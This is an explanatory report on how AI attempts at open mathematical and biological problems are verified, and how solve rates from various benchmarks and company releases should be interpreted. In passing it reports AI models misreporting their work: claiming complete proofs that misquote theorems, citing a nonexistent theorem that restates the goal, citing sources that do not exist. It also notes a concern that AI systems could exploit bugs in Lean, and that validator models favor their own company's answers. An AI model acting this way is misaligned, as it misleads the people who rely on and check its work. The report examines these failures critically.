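When Lean divides one natural number by another, it rounds down, so 4/5 is 0. Suppose a careless translator had Lean treat every quantity in the equation as a natural number. For any n above 4, the left side would be 0, and so would the right side with x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4. Changing x to 1 would handle n = 3 and n = 4. Lean would accept a proof a few lines long, but the real conjecture would still be open.

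Someone who understands the problem therefore has to read the formal statement. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI announced in August. This check was needed more in October, when OpenAI released its 372 results. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 across the whole release.

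Accepting a proof of either a conjecture or its negation removes the one-sidedness of object checking, because a false conjecture is still a solvable task. Two of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled were false. A task is impossible only if the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute the statement, as with the continuum hypothesis.

Not every question is yes-or-no, though. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark turns the problem into three conjectures, one for each number. A system that proved the answer was 6 could immediately refute the other two conjectures, so one discovery could count as three.

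Lean's main drawback is the work of formalization. A written proof can cite a standard theorem in half a line, but a Lean proof can do so only if the theorem is already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Otherwise the system must prove the theorem first, which can take more work than the new argument. The Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, is an extreme case.

A system may therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. Epoch AI chose not to use Lean for its open problems partly because nobody can predict how hard an unknown solution will be to formalize. It also worried that Lean might contain obscure bugs that AI systems could exploit.

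A strict pass mark also leaves out some valuable work. Suppose a system shows that an Erdős conjecture would imply the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. Mathematicians would often accept that as the best available answer on the Erdős conjecture for now, but the system would get no credit.

Once the statements exist, checking takes little enough work to do on a large scale. *OEIS Open* (2026) applies the method to 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which software translated into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the mathematical significance of these conjectures is uncertain.

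### Expert referees

Mathematicians normally judge a proof by reading it. The First Proof project judges AI systems' proofs the same way, using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. The organizers have the solutions, so they know that every problem is solvable. The mathematicians who solved the problems can also tell the organizers how long each one took.

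The project began in February 2026 with an informal trial, *First Proof (2026)*, in which anyone could try ten problems and nobody formally graded the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter test that followed. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from different fields, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organizers first checked that several leading models couldn't solve them in short trials. They then ran four AI systems on their own servers, giving each 24 hours and no human help. A technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 submissions.

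Thirty experts met at Harvard to referee the AI systems' submissions. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each submission to two or three referees. The possible verdicts were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the first two counted as a pass.

A proof with a mathematical gap could still pass if the referee was so confident a competent mathematician could fix the gap that the correction would not need checking. One submission had the right approach, but a referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the write-up. It got major revisions and failed.

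The editors judged five submissions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
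| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

The three university systems are harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. Technical faults disrupted the Princeton run, so that system would probably have scored higher without them.

The time the authors spent on a problem poorly predicted how the AI systems would do. One group needed only a few hours for a topology problem, and all four systems solved it. But Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy needed four to five months of serious work for a problem about lattices, and two of the three systems that submitted an answer solved it essentially flawlessly. Larry Guth spent about two weeks on a geometry problem, working on it a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress on it.

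Referees can grade answers to any problem that experts can understand, and they can recognize a correct proof that looks nothing like the problem author's. ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes with a new approach, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. A program that compared the proof with the author's solution would have been little use for grading it.

Fluent writing can hide a mistake. On the same problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof but misquoted a known theorem at the key step. The theorem holds "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions, but the proof needed it to hold everywhere. The editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error. On Guth's problem, the model cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that does not appear there, and the supposed theorem was essentially the statement the model had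 to prove.

Referees may also reject an argument that is basically sound. One ProofCouncil submission depended on a claim that it wrongly said was in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They debated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors rejected the submission.

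Such borderline cases affect the totals. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best system's score as "six or seven" because some answers were very close to the line between minor and major revisions.

Refereeing the proofs also takes a lot of expert time. If all thirty referees worked for both days of the meeting, they spent 60 expert-days on 39 proofs, or about a day and a half on each. A new system's proofs would need new referee reports. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

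The organizers changed the scoring for the third round, in October 2026, so that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could score below zero for correctness, while a blank answer or an openly partial one got zero. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The penalty is meant to discourage systems from submitting bad proofs that experts then have to read.

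First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten new problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### AI models that screen answers for people

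AI models can do some of the refereeing, but then the score depends on how reliable they are. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems from First Proof's second round. Nine passes were for full solutions that a model-based verifier had accepted, and the tenth was for a partial result. These passes can't be compared directly with the referees' verdicts.

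One way to test automated graders is to check whether they find the errors that experts found. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this with the second-round proofs, but keeps only those on which the referees agreed. This gives a clearer standard but leaves out the disputed proofs, which are probably the hardest to grade.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used models only as a first filter. Its 500 questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and range from mathematics to history and science fiction. The team started with about 3 million unanswered questions and used rules about age, views and votes to cut these to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague, easy or impossible to answer objectively, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

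The team calls its filters validators, because they are meant to rule out wrong answers and can't prove that an answer is right. The main one puts each answer through three stages:

1. A model guesses what question the answer would fit and compares it with the real question.
2. It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model repeats its judgment at each stage, and the answer goes on to the next only if every verdict is favorable.

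To measure how often validators are wrong, the team tested them on 500 questions with known answers from a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam. The published percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers being judged were correct. When the team asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer was correct, it accepted 445, of which 59 were correct. The validator whose accepted answers were most often correct required two models to agree. Only 16 of the 40 answers it accepted were correct, and it rejected the other 49 correct answers.

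This validator gave the correct verdict on 85% of the answers, but one that rejected every answer would have been correct on 87%. When right answers are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a pass can be trusted.

The best-performing model on the 500 unsolved questions was OpenAI's o3-pro. The main validator passed its answers to 75 of them, or 15%. By 22 September 2025, people had checked 46 of those 75 answers and confirmed four. Counting only answers that passed, o3-pro solved 0.8% of the 500 questions if the 29 unchecked answers were all wrong, and 6.6% if they were all right. Across all the models tested, 144 questions had an answer that passed, and people checked 91 of these questions and confirmed answers to ten.

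The share of answers confirmed as correct may be too low, because wrong answers are easier to disprove than right answers are to prove, and reviewers therefore reached more verdicts on wrong ones. A common fault that the validator missed was citing sources that don't exist. Nie and colleagues suggest having models that specialize in web search check the citations.

Validators can also distort comparisons between models. In simple tests, models overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. The three-stage procedure largely removed this bias. Rankings also depended on the validator. Across six validators, four different models came first at least once. Nie and colleagues therefore rank models only by answers that people have confirmed.

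These figures all come from 2025 models. Newer models are probably better judges, but they are also better at writing convincing wrong answers, so anyone using this method today would have to measure the error rates again.

### Laboratory measurements

In biology, researchers can grade an answer by experiment. *The Millennium Problems for Biology*, from Edison Scientific and FutureHouse, two organizations that develop AI for science, lists twelve open problems, each with a criterion for success. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, every problem had to have a measurable result that a standard laboratory can check within days to weeks.

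The fourth problem is to improve Rubisco, the enzyme that plants use to take carbon dioxide from the air. Rubisco sometimes picks up oxygen by mistake, which wastes energy. Its specificity measures how strongly it prefers carbon dioxide, and its turnover measures how fast it works. The problem asks for a combination of the two that no known natural Rubisco has. A laboratory would check a candidate like this:

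1. Prepare the candidate enzyme, along with Rubisco from maize and from the red alga *Galdieria partita*.
2. Measure the specificity of the candidate and the algal enzyme in paired tests.
3. Measure the turnover of the candidate and the maize enzyme in the same way.
4. Accept the candidate only if it is at least as specific as the algal enzyme and at least as fast as the maize enzyme.

The paired tests matter because temperature and other conditions affect the measurements. If a laboratory compared its candidate with a figure published elsewhere, the candidate might look better only because it was tested under more favorable conditions.

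Random error can still produce a false pass. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 candidates that all fall just short, and each has a 5% chance of passing through measurement error. The chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If each candidate has to pass twice, that chance falls to about 5%. The Rubisco criterion doesn't specify how many times to repeat the measurements. A good enzyme may also fail if the laboratory damages it during preparation.

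As with mathematical objects, failing to find the enzyme doesn't show that it can't exist. And a pass would reveal little about how the enzyme was found, because the rules allow both natural and designed candidates.

The eighth problem, designing enzymes that cut proteins at chosen places, tests a repeatable ability and leaves less room for luck. The testers register 20 targets in advance, the designs are due within 24 hours, and more than 80% (at least 17) must work. Once the designers have seen the targets, they may not test or improve their enzymes in the laboratory.

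Some of the criteria still need human judgment. The first problem is to produce living cells from a "plausible" mixture of early chemicals, and experts could disagree about what is plausible. The cells must also carry heritable genetic information. If that is ambiguous or controversial, the default under the rules is to reject the solution, which makes a false pass less likely but a false rejection more likely.

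### How the methods compare

| Method | What it covers | Certainty of a pass | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object checking | Problems that ask for a specific object or number | High for exact checks, lower for numerical evidence | Writing and testing a verifier for each problem | Favors constructions, and can't recognize that a solution doesn't exist |
| Formal proof | Statements that someone can express in Lean | Very high, if the formal statement is right | Translating the problem and the proof | Favors areas that Mathlib covers well |
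| Expert referees | Any proof that experts can follow | Fairly high, but dependent on judgment | Expert time for every new submission | Favors short problems and clear writing |
| Model screening, then people | Almost any question with an objective answer | Low until people confirm it | Model use, then expert time for the answers that pass | May favor persuasive answers and related models |
| Laboratory endpoint | Physical results with a measurable threshold | High if independent repeats agree | Materials, equipment and days to weeks of work | Favors results that a laboratory can measure quickly |

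Which errors matter most depends on what testers want to show. To establish that an AI system has solved an open problem, they need a method that rarely accepts wrong answers, and a Lean proof of a carefully checked statement is the strongest option for mathematics. They need a method that rarely rejects right answers if they want to argue that a system lacks an ability. Lean is weaker for this purpose, because a failed attempt may mean only that the system couldn't formalize a good idea. Having experts read the unfinished attempts would help show whether the ideas were good, but it would bring back much of the work that automatic checking saves.

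## How many unsolved problems have AI systems solved under test?

Most public evidence about AI systems and open problems comes from companies' announcements. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) objects that very little of it comes from controlled experiments. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much people helped. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the mathematical literature.

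Tao adds that the claim that AI can do research mathematics is really many claims, which differ in the tools, problems and fields they cover, the cost, the amount of supervision and the success rate. Someone may reasonably accept one version and reject another, and a single announced solution settles few of them.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, shows why the missing information matters. It presents "a selection of ten results". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That comes to $200 per solution, but OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success. If it had spent $20,000 on those, the real cost would be $2,200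 per solution.

Testers can address most of these complaints by fixing a list of problems in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős, their set of 68 conjectures, partly in response to Tao. They also complain that companies test different models on different problems, so nobody can tell which model is better or when models first became able to solve a problem. On a fixed list, every failure lowers the score. Every attempt has the same published budget, and the models work without human help inside a program that anyone can inspect.

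How much a solution draws on earlier literature depends on which problems are on the list, not on whether the list is fixed. If all the problems are open, a model can't simply repeat a published solution, though it may still solve a problem with a small variation on known work.

### Bloom's 68 conjectures

The 68 conjectures made up about a tenth of the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each model makes one attempt at each conjecture and stops after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. It can also hand parts of the work to subagents, which are separate model runs that it directs.

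Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. GPT-6 Astra disproved conjecture 74, about infinite networks, for $218 in 15 hours. It proved conjecture 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247 in 16 hours.

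Some attempts exceeded the $300 limit because the testing software underestimated their cost. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to hit the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and dropped a third solution, a disproof of conjecture 1, because it had cost $405.

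This correction is fair, but 2 of 68 only approximates what the model would have scored under a true $300 limit. It could check its remaining budget, and the display still showed about $140 left when the model had actually spent $300. It might have worked differently if it had seen the right figure.

At GPT-6 Astra's real prices, the 65 attempts that found nothing cost roughly $560 each, which brings the run's total to about $37,000. At $300 each, the 68 attempts would have cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of the two solutions, including the failures.

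The budget must also cover writing the proof in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but Epoch AI reports that a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model that found the same argument during this test would probably have used up the budget before finishing the Lean proof.

### What more attempts bought

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets or a different setup. Counting every attempt, it solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

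| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 (Erdős–Sós) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Conjecture 1 was probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also has this property, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fractions in these two examples are 50% and about 44%, and mathematicians had found large sets that lowered the fraction to about 22%. GPT-6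 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as we like.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved conjecture. This was 11 times the nominal cost of the main run, for two and a half times as many solved conjectures.

Repeating an attempt made a difference for only a few conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved three in some attempts but not others, and its repeated attempts on 56 more all failed. Adamczewski and Bloom warn against treating 5 of 68 as a benchmark score because the budgets, setup and number of attempts varied.

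By 29 October 2026, the number of problems solved had risen to 17 of the 68, according to the web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. In August, Bloom had roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber, so the change within three months was large. The 17 include solutions by anyone, using any method and budget, so the total isn't any one system's score.

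None of those solutions could have helped the models that Epoch AI had tested by then, because the latest training cutoff among those models was in June. The solutions could help models with later cutoffs, so Epoch AI plans to remove the conjectures that someone had solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

Problems on other new lists are also being solved quickly. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) presents a set of open problems in algebraic combinatorics, and other researchers published solutions to two of them before the paper was finished.

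### The same models on less famous conjectures

Three of the models that solved nothing on Bloom's list solved many of the conjectures in another open set. *OEIS Open* uses 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalog of sequences of whole numbers. With one attempt and $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 (30%). GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

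To lower the cost, newer models were tested on a random sample of 100 of these conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%. These two models and GPT-5.5 solved none of the 68 conjectures from Bloom's list, even though each model had a larger budget of $300 per conjecture.

The main difference is in the problems. A Google DeepMind team had asked its Gemini model to choose, from 2,649 conjectures, 500 that were interesting and non-trivial but not famous, and that looked suitable for automated proof. For 47% of the conjectures finally used, the catalog lists no links or references about the underlying sequence. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Most have probably received little attention, so a model may be the first to make a serious attempt at them.

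Solutions were also much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 on average. If all 345 failed attempts used the full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solved conjecture. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, cost about 80 times as much per solution in the main run on Bloom's list.

The exact number of solved problems depends on the checking software. When Epoch AI rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with Comparator, the program it uses for Bloom's list, the total fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, but accepted two proofs that had been too demanding for the first checker.

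More spending raised the solve rate slowly, by very roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase per conjecture. Access to mathematical papers and a more elaborate agent made no difference.

The Google DeepMind team had earlier tried the same 492 conjectures with AlphaProof Nexus, its own evolutionary search system, which keeps a collection of unfinished proofs and repeatedly has models modify the promising ones. It solved 44 of them, or 9%, at a similar cost per solution. *OEIS Open* cites its own much higher scores as evidence for simple tools and general models. That may be right, but part of the improvement could come from newer models, since AlphaProof Nexus ran mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is two to three months older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

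The team also ran its search on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers and others had by then written in Lean. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. This is not the same as solving nine problems, because some of the statements were parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine statements to seven problems:

- The system clearly settled four of the problems.
- Bloom's website now counts a fifth as solved, but the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and one reading is still open.
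- For the other two, it settled two parts out of three in one case and only a variant in the other. Both problems remain open.

So the same run could support a headline of nine results or of four solved problems.

### Fixed lists without a fixed test

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems also has a published list, which Epoch expanded to 50 problems on 31 July 2026. But its public record mainly shows who has solved which problems, including solutions that people found elsewhere. The project doesn't give every solver the same budget.

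On 11 August Epoch AI marked one of the problems, finding a polynomial with the symmetries called M23, as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally marked another, finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, as solved by AI. This matrix is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. For example, the rows 1, 1 and 1, −1 form a Hadamard matrix of order 2. Finding a grid of order 668 is hard, but a computer can quickly check one by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

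Both solutions involved people and AI, so Epoch AI had to decide who deserved the credit. It relied mainly on how the solvers described their work. One member of the M23 team said, "The boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear." Epoch AI's rule at the time was to credit AI only if it had clearly supplied the core ideas, so the humans got the credit. For the matrix, an Anthropic researcher credited three humans and the company's model, Claude. Epoch AI credited the AI but said it would revise its verdict if the humans turned out to have contributed much to the central ideas.

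In September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It applied the label to several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. Counting them this way raised the number of AI solutions, though no new problems had been solved.

The list has also changed. In March Epoch AI removed a problem that already had an AI-generated solution, because it had decided that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. In July it removed another that, in hindsight, was not notable enough. These corrections are reasonable, but they mean the list isn't completely fixed in advance, since problems can be removed after people learn more about them.

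Failures are harder to count than successes. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website in June. It also sells access to the programs that check solutions, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A company with those programs can make as many private attempts as it likes, so Tao's questions about other announcements would also apply to any success it announced.

HorizonMath automatically grades AI systems on the same set of problems. Some of those problems have already been solved, so an accepted answer doesn't always mean that a system has solved an open problem.

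### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI released its 372 results in 722 papers on 6 October 2026. It also said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. Reporting the number attempted was an improvement on announcing only successes, because it gives an overall success rate of about 9%.

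Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed only 63% of the 372 results, about 234, as full solutions. Another 27%, about 100, settle special cases, and the rest make other kinds of progress. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate from 9% to about 6%.

Computers had checked only some of the proofs. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts (42%) in Lean. There were originally 722, but OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error. There are almost two manuscripts for each of the 372 results, so we can't tell from this percentage how many of the problems have a checked solution. Leech and colleagues consider the 14 repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

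OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation for each problem that yielded a result. That is very roughly $100 to $1,000. The average excludes the problems that yielded nothing, about ten for every one that yielded a result. If failed attempts used as much computation as successful ones, the total was about 32 hours per result, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000.

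OpenAI said that the advance on the Riemann hypothesis didn't come from the standard procedure, so it probably cost much more than average. Almost all the other results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The article quotes *Scientific American*, which contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. That solution took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing.

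OpenAI released prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see how much guidance most of the other prompts contained. They also couldn't repeat the test, because the model was unreleased. OpenAI published statistics on how many problems it tried, but these don't show which problems the model failed on or whether they were harder than the ones it solved.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

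The table shows the main results together. Where several models took the same test, it gives the best one.

| Set | Date | Conditions | Solved / attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős statements in Lean | First half of 2026 | Google DeepMind's proof search | 9 of 353 statements |
| OEIS Open | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, one attempt, $50 | 147 of 492 |
| OEIS Open, random sample | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, one attempt, $200 | 44 of 100 |
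| FrontierMath Erdős, main run | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt, $300 and 72 hours | 2 of 68 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, varying budgets, over $220,000 in total | 5 of 68 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, solved by anyone | 29 October 2026 | Any person or AI system, any budget | 17 of 68 |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | September 2026 | Any person or AI system, any budget | Several of about 50 |
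| OpenAI's October release | 6 October 2026 | Unreleased model, tested by OpenAI | 372 results from about 4,000 problems, about 234 of them full solutions |

OpenAI's 9% and GPT-6 Astra's 3% on Bloom's list are based on different definitions of success, and applying the stricter one to both could reverse their order. Bloom's list requires a complete solution with a Lean proof. If 42% of OpenAI's 234 full solutions had a Lean proof, its score would be about 98 out of 4,000, or 2.5%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's. This calculation doesn't show that OpenAI's unreleased model was worse.

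The choice of problems matters even more. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of one set of open conjectures and none of another, so a solve rate means little unless we know which problems were tested. Bloom picked the Erdős problems that looked hardest and most interesting, while OpenAI's list was nearly 60 times as long and covered most broad areas of mathematics. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. The later rate of 9% is no evidence that OpenAI's models got worse, because the later problems may have been harder.

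The number of attempts could differ too. GPT-6 Astra's official score allows one attempt per conjecture. OpenAI says most results came from one prompt, but that doesn't rule out running the same prompt many times. The number of attempts could determine whether conjecture 571 counts as solved, because GPT-6 Astra solved it in one of three attempts.

The two efforts overlap on Bloom's 68 conjectures. By the end of October, 17 of these had been solved, so OpenAI's October model had solved at most 25% of the list. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% in the official run and 7% across all its attempts. Some of that gap may come from a better model, and some from a larger budget or from not having to write every proof in Lean. To separate these effects, Epoch AI would need to run the October model on all 68 conjectures, with the same $300 limit and one attempt at each.

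## How should a solve rate on unsolved problems be read?

A solve rate of 3% could mean that a model has a 3% chance on every problem, or that it always solves the same 3% and never the rest. The rate can change when testers raise the budget, drop a faulty problem or choose a different list. The formulas below show how much each of these matters.

### What two successes can tell us

GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 conjectures in the main run, or 2.9%. With so few successes, luck matters a lot. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, using a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. The exact version, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, has two ends:

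- At the lower end, a model would solve two or more of the 68 only 2.5% of the time. This rate is 0.4%.
- At the upper end, it would solve two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This is the p for which (1 − p)^68 + 68p(1 − p)^67 + 2278p²(1 − p)^66 = 0.025, or 10.2%.

The true rate could therefore be about 1 in 280 or 1 in 10.

The other four models solved none. A model with success rate p fails on all n problems with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

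1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 4.3% for n = 68. A score of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate above the 2.9% that GPT-6 Astra achieved. If two models were equally good, and exactly one of them solved each of two conjectures, GPT-6 Astra would get both a quarter of the time.

The repeated attempts are better evidence that GPT-6 Astra is stronger, at least on conjecture 74. It succeeded in all five of its attempts after the main run, while the other four models failed once each. If all nine attempts had the same chance of success, the four failures would all come from the other models only 1 time in 126.

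Many AI papers instead use a normal approximation, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For 2 of 68 it gives −1.1% to 7.0%, and for 0 of 68 it gives 0% to 0%, which implies no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary, they prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is 0.8% to 10.1% for 2 of 68.

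### What the interval assumes

These intervals are calculated as if the problems were a random sample from a larger collection and the results were independent. Bloom's list meets neither condition. He picked the problems that looked hardest and most interesting, so 2.9% is not an estimate of the solve rate on the rest of the 652 open Erdős problems.

Some of the conjectures are also related. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a single new insight might answer all seven problems about Sidon sets, though this would surprise them. Solving all seven would raise GPT-6 Astra's score from 2 to 9 of 68, or 13%, which is above the top of the exact interval. In simulations with groups of related questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal approximation failed on small tests even with the standard correction for grouping.

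*OEIS Open* tested the newer models on a random sample of 100 of its 492 conjectures. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of them, which suggests that it would solve about 216 of the full set at the same budget. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 54%, or about 168 to 267 conjectures. The true uncertainty is slightly smaller, because the sample is about a fifth of the whole set.

The result of running the same model on Bloom's 68 conjectures again is much less uncertain. GPT-6 Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, always for less than $300, while every solution to the other three conjectures it solved cost more. A second run with a true $300 limit would probably solve two again.

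### Problems that should not count

A solve rate also depends on which problems are counted. *From Solvers to Research* warns that Google DeepMind's figure of 13 out of 700 Erdős problems is not a success rate for proofs. The figure combines four new solutions with nine old ones, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open. Leaving out the nine problems with old solutions lowers the rate from 1.9% to at most 0.6% (4 of 691).

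*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on a list of 100 problems in geometric analysis that excluded famous ones. Eight turned out to have been solved before the test, two of them by the model while it was preparing the list. The model answered 11 of the other 92, nine of them correctly, so its solve rate was 9 of 92, or 9.8%. Adding its two earlier successes would make it 11 of 94, or 11.7%. The share of its answers that were right, 9 of 11 or 82%, measures how far to trust the model when it claims a solution.

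Unsolvable items lower the score of every system. If a share u of the problems has no reachable solution, a system that scores s overall has solved s / (1 − u) of the problems that anyone could solve. Suppose a system solves 9 of 50:

| Share with no reachable solution | Highest possible score | Score on all 50 | Score on the solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% | 20% |
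| 40% | 60% | 18% | 30% |

The 10% and 40% are Epoch AI's rough limits for its own set. The correction doesn't change the ranking of systems tested on the same problems, but it matters when interpreting trends. If 40% of a set is unsolvable, scores will level off at 60%, and a forecaster might mistake this for a limit on the models' ability.

Repeated failures are weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each solvable problem on each run, so it fails all four runs on 24% of them. A problem it fails all four times then has a 32% chance of being unsolvable if 10% of the set is unsolvable, and a 74% chance if 40% is, so the estimate depends mostly on the share assumed to be unsolvable at the start.

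### More attempts, same model

If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k. The expected number of problems that it solves at least once is the sum, over all problems, of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

Here are three invented sets of ten problems. The average pᵢ in each set is 10%, so a model that tries every problem in a set once should solve one.

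| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten problems: 10% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Two problems: 40%, eight: 2.5% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| One problem: 100%, nine: 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-6 Astra's successes on Bloom's list were concentrated on a few conjectures. It completed 192 attempts on the 61 conjectures that it tried more than once, and 14 of those attempts succeeded. The successes covered five conjectures, two of which accounted for ten of the successes. If the successes had fallen on attempts at random, they would have covered about 13 conjectures.

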